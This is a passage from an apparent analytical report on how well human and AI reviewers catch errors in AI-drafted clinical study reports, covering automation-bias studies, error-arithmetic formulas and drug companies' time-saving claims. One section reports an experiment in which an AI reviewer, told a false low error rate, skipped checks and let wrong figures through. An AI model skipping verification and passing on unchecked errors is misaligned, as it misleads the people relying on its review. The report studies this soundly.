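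These comparisons suggest that catch rates will differ between types of error in the same CSR. A number that contradicts another part of the text is most like the errors the radiologists found, though in a CSR the two passages may be a hundred pages apart. To catch a number that is wrong throughout the text, a reviewer has to search through tables, as the biostatisticians did. An unjustified claim about safety is more like the flaws that *BMJ* reviewers mostly missed. None of the five studies gave people a source and asked them to find a required fact missing from the whole text, so none provides a catch rate for the three missing liver injuries.

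## Catch rates when AI wrote the draft

No published test appears to have asked reviewers to find planted errors in an AI-drafted CSR or a similar regulatory document. Eser and colleagues report that the experts who assessed the AutoIND drafts found many faults, including missing control-group results and missing data on the animals' exposure to the drug. But nobody knew how many faults the drafts contained, so the assessment doesn't give a catch rate.

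The closest evidence comes from patient care and radiology, where researchers have given physicians AI drafts or advice with known errors. The physicians often let the errors through, but it is much less clear that they did so because the text came from an AI.

### Physicians answering patients' messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the most similar study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In a simulation, twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of these, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, so they caught about a third. One physician corrected all four.

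Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply misspelled a drug's name, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with clear signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis error.

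The ketoacidosis reply is this study's closest parallel to a CSR that leaves out three liver injuries, because every sentence about stomach viruses could have been true. But the physicians had an easier task than a CSR reviewer would, because the warning signs were in the patient's message, while the liver injuries would be in a large set of tables.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty reply without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the reply and left the error in. A company therefore can't take edits as evidence that the reviewer found the error.

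In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 95% that they were helpful, and 70% that they were accurate, so some seem to have trusted the drafts despite doubts about their accuracy. The survey can't show that trust caused the misses, because there were too few sceptics for a comparison.

A more important limitation is that the physicians reviewed no replies written by people. They might have missed the same errors in a reply from a nurse or a colleague. Biostatisticians missed slightly more than half of the errors planted in PROVE's tables, which no language model had written. To find out whether AI authorship matters, Biro and colleagues would have needed to plant the same errors in human-written replies and, ideally, vary the author labels independently of who wrote each reply.

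Staff who deal with real patients can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of their AI-written drafts. The AI drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of the messages never got a response, so the low rate doesn't show that staff checked the drafts carefully. A CSR team has less freedom to ignore a draft, because it has to produce a report either from the draft or by hand.

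### Radiologists editing simulated drafts

A small radiology study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), did include a comparison without AI. One radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest scans, starting some from a standard template describing a normal chest and others from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and inserted one to three errors in half of them, such as an invented or missing finding.

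An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the final reports. Reports averaged 0.27 errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with templates (about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29), a difference that was not statistically significant. The faulty drafts evidently did not cause a very large increase in errors, but with three readers the study could have missed a smaller but still considerable one.

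The researchers don't say how many of the planted errors the readers caught. The drafts also contained correct findings, which may have helped the readers enough to offset the planted errors. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not, which would draw attention to an invented finding but not to a missing one. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company, and one of them co-founded it.

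### Physicians given wrong advice

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is a common explanation for missed errors in AI text. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias with a language model, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

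Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points.

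If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. That is a big effect for advice that the physicians were free to ignore. However, the other group had good advice rather than none. Physicians working alone might also have scored about 73%, which would mean the wrong recommendations failed to help but did no other harm.

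A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
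|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Like the trial in Pakistan, this comparison sets wrong suggestions against right ones, not against unaided work. But a lack of help is unlikely to explain a fall to 20%, because radiologists who can rate mammograms would probably do better than that alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the harm directly. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with links to its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

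The AI helped the physicians on average, but when it was wrong, they abandoned correct answers about a third of the time. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, a protection that CSR reviewers usually lack. A reviewer who opens the draft first has no answer of their own to defend. This gives some support to having experts note the main findings in the tables before they read an AI draft, although nobody has tested this on a CSR.

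### How much people edit AI-written notes

Experiments put people in an unusual situation, so evidence of what physicians do with AI drafts at work is also useful. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Among the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing figures, physicians left 14.9% unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words.

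These figures don't necessarily show carelessness, because an unedited note may have been a good one. The physicians also rated 356 drafts and gave 68% a perfect score, but 5.3% had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a statement that the patient had diabetes. Taylor does not link the ratings to the edits, so the pilot can't show how often a physician left a serious error in place.

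The amount of editing may mostly reflect personal taste. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they typically changed about a third of the words in the notes for which the vendor had data. Family physicians gave some of their drafts much lower scores but typically changed only 8% of the words. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% on average. A company that tracks edits to AI-drafted CSRs will therefore learn little about catch rates from the total amount of editing, though a sudden drop in one reviewer's edits might be worth investigating.

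Physicians' own accounts vary just as much. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of 141 scribe users said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. People may overstate how carefully they check, and a survey can't count the errors they never noticed.

### Why reviewers might miss errors in AI drafts

Four explanations come up repeatedly for why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts. Language models write fluently and rarely hedge, reviewers have no memory of the data, a run of correct drafts builds trust, and errors are rare. All are plausible, but the evidence for each is fairly limited.

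Fluency, the concern Joshua Kim raised in the conference session, is probably the most popular explanation and the least tested. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. In the mammography experiment, the suggestions were ratings on a scale, not persuasive prose, and they still misled most of the radiologists. Fluent text therefore isn't necessary for automation bias, though it might make the bias worse.

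Evidence from AI scribes gives some indirect support to the explanation from memory. A physician who reads a scribe's note was at the consultation and can compare the note with what happened. Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes found that notes on telephone calls sometimes presented the patient's history as a physical examination. The physician who took the call would know at once that there had been no examination, but someone reading the note a month later would first have to find out that the consultation was by telephone.

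Being at the consultation may also help people notice omissions. The physicians in the Davis pilot reported omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated, more than any other kind of error. Fox and colleagues, whose AI panel could check each note against a record of the consultation, found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The tools and standards differed, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think the physicians couldn't notice missing facts. CSR reviewers are in a worse position if nobody on the team has worked through the tables. But no experiment has compared reviewers who know the data with reviewers who don't on the same AI draft.

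The effect of trust is harder to judge because the evidence is mixed. Dratsch and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility. But every radiologist saw those ten, so the study had no comparison group without them, and their effect is unknown.

The nearest comparison of AI and human authorship suggests that people may be more sceptical of AI. It comes from breast screening, where many programmes have two readers examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI.

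The second readers corrected the AI's mistakes more often than those of the human first readers, but not necessarily because they distrusted the AI. It raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and its false alarms may have been easier to recognise. Because of them, final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%). Confirming or rejecting one opinion about an image is also quite different from looking for a wrong number in a long report.

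The last explanation is that people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Psychologists who study visual search call this the prevalence effect. In many laboratory experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, perhaps because they got used to answering that nothing was there. Not every experiment has reproduced the effect, and in some it largely disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer. A QC reader can usually go back to a page, so the effect may be smaller in CSR review than in a quick search of an image.

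None of the studies of physicians can settle this, because errors were common in all of them. Errors appeared in 4 of 18 replies (22%) in the study by Biro and colleagues, in 12 of 40 suggestions (30%) in the one by Dratsch and colleagues, and in half the cases for the group with altered advice in the Pakistan trial. Physicians still missed many errors, so rarity can't be the only cause. Biro and colleagues suggest that the mostly correct drafts may have reduced the physicians' vigilance, but they didn't test this by giving some physicians many faulty drafts and others very few. If the prevalence effect applies to AI drafts, catch rates will be even lower when a good tool makes only a few errors in a whole report.

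### Training and warnings

Training on AI did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and those given altered recommendations still did worse. They might have done even worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In the *BMJ* experiment on peer reviewers, the benefit of training had faded after six months, which is another reason not to rely on a single course.

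General warnings may not do much either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. A notice at the top of every AI-drafted CSR warning of possible errors would probably have the same problem, since it gives the reviewer no reason to check any particular sentence more closely.

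A warning about a specific case seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

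This is encouraging because the researchers assigned the aids at random and the comparison group also had flawed advice. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. It also measured diagnostic reasoning rather than a catch rate. The result doesn't show what physicians did when the light was green and the recommendation was wrong, which is the case a CSR team should worry about most.

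### Source links

Links can make a wrong statement more convincing. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists saw the AI's answer and then judged whether each cited source supported it. The table covers the 48 cases in which the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
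| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The difference is very large for such a small sample, but the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who was already unsure may have been more inclined both to see support in a source and to change the answer. Some questions may also have been harder than others.

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting citation, the AI's answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. Citations also helped people who started with a wrong answer to accept a correct one. In a CSR, too, a sentence that links to a matching number will usually be right, with exceptions such as the interim nausea count of 31.

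Readers of the basketball summaries described earlier worked faster with links but found no more errors. Together with the dermatology results, this suggests that a reviewer should use a link to check whether the source is the right one, not just whether the number appears in it. A company could support this check by having its review software show the table's title, population and data cutoff next to the number.

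A link to the source also doesn't help if the reviewer never checks the number against it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures. Each brief had at most one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or another company. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. It never missed an error in a figure it had looked up.

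The test isn't direct evidence about people, who can look at the right cell and still overlook a mistake. But it separates errors missed because nobody checked the number from errors missed because the check was done badly, which a catch rate counts together. If review software recorded which links a reviewer opened, a company could make the same distinction in a seeded-error test. More training might help a reviewer who checked the number badly, while one who never opened the link may need more time or a stricter procedure.

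### A second reader

A second reader could catch some of what the first one missed, but none of the studies of physicians tested this on AI-written text. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which an AI replaced the second radiologist. The programme found about as many cancers as with two radiologists, but 38% more cases went to arbitration because the readers disagreed.

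The AI in ScreenTrustCAD read the images independently. For a CSR, the equivalent would be two people reviewing the draft separately and then comparing comments. A second reviewer who sees the first one's comments may assume that the unmarked passages are fine. Reviewing separately should avoid this, but someone then has to resolve more disagreements, some of which will be about wording rather than errors.

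### Flags and the errors without one

The evidence on flags closest to drug companies' own work comes from cleaning trial data, the step before anyone makes the tables. In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025) tested Octozi, a tool that combines a language model with fixed rules to flag inconsistencies in patients' records. A typical inconsistency would be a drug that does not suit the side effect it is meant to treat. All three authors work for the company that makes the tool.

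Ten experienced reviewers spent 30 minutes checking synthetic cancer-trial records in a spreadsheet, then 30 minutes checking similar records with Octozi. The share of wrong judgements fell from 54.67% to 8.48%. This sounds as if reviewers went from missing half the errors to missing hardly any, but the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Spreadsheet | Octozi |
|---|---|---|
| Records judged | 75 | 224 |
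| Real errors among them | 34 | 108 |
| Errors found | 29 (85%) | 96 (89%) |
| Errors missed | 5 | 12 |
| False alarms | 36 | 7 |

Almost all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The catch rate rose by less than four percentage points, and the spreadsheet phase had only 34 errors, so the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate in that phase alone runs from about 70% to 94%. The trial therefore provides no good evidence that Octozi helped people find more of the errors in the records they judged. Reducing false alarms is still valuable, because each false alarm sends an unnecessary question to a hospital.

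Even the smaller gain may not be due to the tool. Everyone used the spreadsheet first, so by the time they used Octozi they had more practice, including a training session on records with known errors. About half of the records they judged contained an error, so the trial did not test what happens when errors are rare. The catch rates also leave out errors in records that nobody reached in the 30 minutes.

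The tool alone caught 97.5% of the errors in the synthetic data, more than the 89% caught by people using it. If it performed equally well on the records in the experiment, it flagged about 105 of the 108 errors. The reviewers found 96, so they must have rejected or overlooked at least nine correct flags. They also removed many of its false alarms, since precision was 77.2% for the tool alone and 93.2% for people using it. In this trial, dismissing correct flags seems to have been a bigger problem than trusting the tool too much.

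That leaves about three errors that Octozi did not flag. Purri and colleagues do not report whether the reviewers found them, and three would be too few to estimate a catch rate anyway. For a weaker tool, this number matters a great deal. The overall catch rate with an aid is:

overall catch rate = f × a + (1 − f) × u

Here f is the share of errors that the aid flags, a is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer accepts as real, and u is the reviewer's catch rate for unflagged errors.

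Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors without an aid. With the aid, they accept 95% of the correct flags but check everything else less carefully, so they catch only 20% of the unflagged errors. If the aid flags 80% of the errors, the overall catch rate rises to 80%. If it flags fewer than 40%, the reviewers would do better without it.

The same aid can help reviewers catch one kind of error and cause them to miss more of another. Suppose it flags 80% of the wrong numbers but only 10% of the omissions. With the same invented rates, the catch rate for wrong numbers rises from 50% to 80%, while the catch rate for omissions falls from 50% to 27.5%. A test with mostly wrong numbers would show a large improvement, even though reviewers had become less likely to notice an omission such as the three missing liver injuries. The 20% catch rate for unflagged errors is a guess, because none of the studies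 described here measured how closely people read the text that an aid leaves unmarked.

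## How many errors remain and how much time is saved

A company can estimate how many errors are left in a finished report if it knows how many the draft contained and what share of them each check misses:

residual errors = statements × error rate × share missed by the first check × share missed by the second check

A hypothetical CSR with 2,000 numbers, of which 1% are wrong, has 20 errors. If programmed checks catch 80% of them, four remain. If reviewers then catch half of those, two remain.

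Two errors is an average over many such reports. If errors occurred independently, about one report in seven would have none, and a few would have five or more. Real errors often come in groups, as when a parser shifts a column, so more reports would have no errors and some would have a great many.

The formula covers only what is in the text. The three missing liver injuries are not among the 2,000 numbers, so their omission would be an additional residual error. The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers notice but don't fully correct, and new errors that corrections introduce.

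### Why separate catch rates don't multiply

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors that the programs miss. But a company that tested its reviewers separately would have measured that 50% on all kinds of errors, including those that programs find easily.

Suppose the reviewers catch 57.5% of the 16 errors that the programs also catch, but only 20% of the other four. On average they find 10 of the 20 (9.2 + 0.8), so a separate test of the reviewers correctly gives a catch rate of 50%. In the real workflow, the programs remove the 16 errors first, and the reviewers catch only 20% of the remaining four. This leaves an average of 3.2 errors, instead of the two that a 50% catch rate would predict.

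The test of PROVE shows how inaccurate the multiplication can be. Lu and colleagues planted only errors that PROVE has rules for, so its best version would leave almost none for a person to find. The biostatisticians' catch rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people would catch the errors that the software misses.

Errors that the programs miss can also be easier for people to catch. No arithmetic rule would catch "or" in place of "and" in a description of the patients, but a physician who knows the trial might notice it at once. If reviewers caught 80% of the four errors the programs missed, only 0.8 would remain. If the programs catch 80% of all errors and the reviewers, working separately, catch 50%, anything from zero to four errors could remain, depending on how much their misses overlap.

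To narrow this range, a company needs to measure how often reviewers catch the errors that the programmed checks miss, and that requires a large test. If the programs catch 80% of planted errors, the experimenter has to plant about 75 to leave 15 for the reviewers.

### A second reader

The same problem arises with two human readers. If each catches 50% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 25%. One reader would therefore miss two of the four remaining errors, and adding a second would reduce that to one.

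Now suppose that half the errors are easy, with a catch rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 10%. Each reader still catches 50% on average, but two readers together miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. A third reader would lower this only to about 36%, since almost all the remaining errors are hard. A company would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as searching the tables for omissions, than from a third person reading the same text in the same way.

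Tiredness can also make readers miss the same errors. In *Good Review Process*, Forjanic Klapproth (2025), a medical writing consultant, writes that reviewers typically make many comments in the first 10 to 15 pages and then fewer as they lose concentration. She gives no data for this, but it is plausible. If two people both start on page 1, they will both be tired when they reach the safety section, so one of them could start there instead.

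The article's remedy is for each expert to read only the sections in their field. This should keep them fresh, but a company that follows the advice can't assume that four experts have all read the same sentence.

There is some evidence that rounds of expert comments do little to improve a CSR. In *Missed Opportunities in the Review and Revision of Clinical Study Reports*, Bernhardt and Cuppan (2012) studied two cases at a large drug company and found that document review did not demonstrably improve quality. Two cases at one company can't show that review never helps, and they concern comments on drafts, not line-by-line QC. Still, the number of people who have commented on a report is a poor guide to how many errors it contains.

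### When checking everything pays

Checking takes time, so a company may wonder whether a full check is worth it. The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* put a price on both sides. An AI reviewer's instructions valued each lookup in the accounts at 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief therefore cost 27 minutes:

threshold = 27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes = 4.5%

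A full check costs less than the errors it prevents only when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

The 4.5% is a share of briefs, each with at most one wrong figure. The equivalent for a single number is 3 minutes of checking ÷ 600 minutes lost per error, or 0.5%. In the invented CSR, 1% of the numbers are wrong. Checking all 2,000 takes 100 hours and can prevent 20 errors that would take up 200 hours, so it is worth doing. After the programmed checks, however, only four numbers (0.2%) are wrong, and on these figures a full human check would take more time than it saved, since the same 100 hours could prevent the loss of at most 40.

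A checker who misses some errors needs a higher error rate to be worth the time:

threshold = time per check ÷ (catch rate × cost of an escaped error)

With a catch rate of 50%, the threshold rises from 0.5% of numbers to 1%. With 20%, it rises to 2.5%.

The experiment also measured how the AI reviewer's catch rate depended on the amount of checking, using 25 faulty briefs at each level.

| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
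|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first lookup helped most because the reviewer was fairly good at picking a suspicious figure. A random lookup would have exposed the error only 15% of the time. Each further lookup added eight or nine percentage points.

A partial check therefore had some value, but the reviewer rarely made one. When it could choose how much to check and knew the true error rate, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews. It usually checked none when 2% of briefs were wrong, and always checked all nine when 10% or more were wrong.

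In another part of the experiment, the instructions gave the error rate as 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Using the stated time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of trouble. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference.

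The paper states that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The reviewer had the costs in its instructions and may only have followed them, while people get tired, misread lines and rarely know what an error will cost. The result is still a reason for a company not to announce that its drafting tool is 97% accurate unless it has measured the tool's accuracy on the same kind of document.

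*Counting the Bandages* also presents a mathematical model in which a better drafting tool may not lead to cleaner documents, because people who weigh their time against the harm from errors check less as the drafts improve. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error leads to a loss of ten hours. Under the best policy, about 0.85% of documents then go out with an error, whether the tool gets 3% of drafts wrong or 30%. The share falls only when the tool becomes so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time.

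The model allows at most one important error per draft, which is unrealistic for a CSR, and it assumes that people judge the error rate correctly. But it shows why a company can't assume that halving the errors in its drafts will halve the errors in its final reports.

### Errors that could affect approval or patients

Ten hours may be about right for a wrong visit date that someone later has to explain in a letter, but it is far too low for an error that delays a drug's approval. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of hours assumed per error, so doubling that number halves the threshold.

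| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold for a nine-figure brief | Threshold for one number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 hours | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.045% | 0.005% |

According to Anthropic's customer story about Novo Nordisk, each day of delay can cost a drug company up to $15 million in potential revenue. At that maximum, if one escaped error in 10,000 delayed approval by a day, an escaped error would cost $1,500 on average, or 10 hours of a reviewer's time at an assumed $150 an hour. If one in 100 did, the average would be $150,000, or 1,000 hours. In that second case, a full check would be worth its cost if more than one number in 20,000 was wrong, and the invented CSR would have a far higher error rate than that even after the programmed checks.

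The hourly cost and both shares are invented, and $15 million is the top of a range that counts revenue, not profit. But the comparison shows that the answer depends mainly on how often an error has serious consequences, which no study described here has measured.

Harm to patients is even harder to include in the formula, because there is no accepted way to weigh an injured patient against an hour of a reviewer's time. A company could reasonably use the formula for visit dates and site addresses, but always have someone check deaths, serious side effects and the main efficacy results, whatever the error rate.

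Proving that a check is unnecessary also gets harder as the threshold falls. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold, a company needs roughly this many consecutive items without an error:

clean items needed ≈ 3 ÷ threshold

That means 67 error-free briefs at 4.5%, and 60,000 error-free numbers at 0.005%, or 30 error-free CSRs of the hypothetical size. The auditors would also have to catch every error, since any they miss will make the tool look better than it is.

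### What the time claims cover

Drug companies have published much more about time than about residual errors. Their figures cover different stages of the work.

| Claim | Stage | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Merck: from 180 hours to 80 | A first draft that people have reviewed | McKinsey, which helped build the tool |
| Merck: from two or three weeks to three or four days | "Completing" a CSR | McKinsey |
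| Novo Nordisk: 90% less writing time | Writing, before review and approval | A Novo Nordisk director, quoted by Anthropic, which supplies the model |
| Novo Nordisk: from over ten weeks to ten minutes | "Producing" clinical study documentation | Anthropic |
| Novo Nordisk: review cycles halved | Review, with no starting figure | Anthropic |

None of these sources explains how anyone measured the time or how many reports the figures cover. Business Standard's *Global pharma uses AI to speed drug timelines, but adoption remains uneven* is even vaguer, citing an MSD executive who says that approval documentation now takes days instead of weeks.

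Merck's 180 and 80 hours are the most useful figures, because they include some human review. According to McKinsey, the tool generates a draft in five minutes, so people must spend nearly all of the 80 hours preparing, editing and checking. One person could not work 80 hours in three or four days, so the 80 hours are probably a total for several people.

The 80 hours cover only the work up to the first draft, though. The statistician, the physician and the other experts may still make several rounds of comments. McKinsey also describes the shorter time as the time to "complete" a CSR, but if that meant an approved report, it would leave almost no time for those rounds.

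Merck's claim of 50% fewer errors is also about drafts. If the invented CSR started with 10 errors instead of 20, the number of residual errors under the formula would also halve, but only if those 10 were as easy to catch and reviewers checked as carefully as before.

Novo Nordisk's two figures for writing time, a cut from ten weeks to ten minutes and a 90% reduction, can't describe the same thing. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 24,000 minutes, so a cut to ten minutes would be a reduction of more than 99.9%. The ten minutes are presumably the time the software takes to generate a document. They evidently exclude review and approval, since Waheed Jowiya, the director quoted on the 90%, says the tool gets documents to people for those steps.

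The claim about halved review cycles does concern that later work. Anthropic attributes the faster approvals to reviewers' growing satisfaction with the drafts. Better drafts would speed up approvals, but so would reviewers trusting the tool more and checking less. A seeded-error test before and after the change could have distinguished the two explanations.

If a tool saves time but lets more errors through, a company can calculate how expensive an error has to be before the tool stops paying:

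break-even cost of an error = time saved per document ÷ extra errors per document

If Merck's tool saved 100 hours per report and left one extra error in each, the tool would save time overall only if dealing with that error took less than 100 hours. *Counting the Bandages* applies this calculation to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 for a task it handled badly. Consultants who used GPT-4 and received an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes on average and got 60.0% of answers right, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without AI. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if each additional wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to deal with.

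### How much of the time goes on review

Forjanic Klapproth writes that, according to a survey of European Medical Writers Association (EMWA) members, review cycles take about 60% of the time needed to complete a clinical study report, and up to 73%. The source is Hamilton's 2014 article *Effective authoring of clinical study reports*, published in EMWA's journal. Hamilton does not give either percentage, but both can be reconstructed from the article.

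Hamilton asked people who attended an EMWA workshop between 2008 and 2013 how long each step typically took for a moderately complex phase 3 trial with 200 to 400 patients. Seventy-eight people answered the questions about drafting and review. They reported an average of 16.9 working days from final TFLs to a first draft, and another 25.7 from there to the final report. The second step takes up 60% of the 42.6-day total.

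The 73% seems to come from the longest times that anyone gave, which were 45 days for the first draft and 120 for the rest. These add up to 165 days, or 33 weeks, which is also the maximum that Forjanic Klapproth quotes for a whole CSR. But the two times may have come from different people, so the largest share of time that anyone reported spending on review could be higher or lower than 73%.

These are also calendar days, not hours of work, and they include days when a writer was waiting for comments. Hamilton suggests that the wide range, from 3 to 120 days, may reflect how many rounds of review the client wanted. The average was 2.6 rounds. So the survey supports the claim that more than half of the time between final tables and final report came after the first draft, but not that reviewing took 60% of the work.

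(One of the article's own figures may need checking. The row for quality assurance has the same average, spread, range and number of respondents as the row for closing the trial database, so somebody may have copied one into the other.)

The survey is old, but it gives a rough idea of how much a faster first draft could shorten the whole process. The table applies the companies' claims to Hamilton's averages.

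| Change | Working days from final TFLs to final report | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | – |
| First draft takes 56% less time (Merck's 180 to 80 hours) | 33.2 | 22% |
| First draft takes 90% less time (Novo Nordisk) | 27.4 | 36% |
| First draft is instant | 25.7 | 40% |
| First draft takes 90% less time and later work takes half as long | 14.5 | 66% |

If review is no faster, even an instant draft saves only 40% of the total time. The saving would be smaller if an AI draft took longer to review than a human one. If the first draft took 90% less time but the later work took 59% longer, there would be no saving.

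Review time also limits how much AI can speed up other work. OpenAI announced that AI models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to *Counting the Bandages*, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, so even if the AI finished instantly, the reviewed work would be at most 3.7 times faster.

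### When editing takes longer than writing

Editing an AI draft can take longer than writing from scratch if too much of the draft is wrong or unwanted. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a recent Dartmouth news release, says that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would spend writing the replies themselves.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how many changes a clinician would have to make to an AI draft, but did not measure time. They split a clinician's own reply into sentences and used a language model to look for matching content in the draft. Anything missing from the draft counted as an addition, and anything in the draft without a match counted as a deletion. They combined the two into a score, where 1 means the draft needs no changes.

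Seegmiller and colleagues tested commercial models on 100 partly synthetic messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a score of 0.26. Its drafts contained 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content appeared in those replies. One of the researchers' own small models scored 0.25. The researchers conclude that these models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26%.

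That reduction is smaller than it sounds because the score compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and writing a new reply, not with writing one from scratch. For a final reply of ten sentences, the average figures for Gemini imply that the clinician starts with a draft of about 21 sentences, keeps four, deletes 17 and writes about six new ones. Editing is faster than writing all ten sentences only if reading and deleting an unwanted sentence takes less than about a quarter as long as writing a new one.

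A draft can score low without being wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft of another clinician's, it scored only 0.24, so clinicians would apparently change each other's replies about as much as they would change Gemini's. But some of the differences were important omissions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%.

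In the Dartmouth release, Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch, and that the share edited probably has to fall below 30% before drafts bring a substantial benefit. He also says that, according to physicians he works with, drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The team plans to measure editing time in future work.

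A CSR takes much longer to write than a reply of about 70 words, so an AI draft can save more time. But long drafts, such as AutoIND's, are a danger in both cases. Before deleting a paragraph from a clinical report, an editor has to check that it doesn't contain the only mention of something important.
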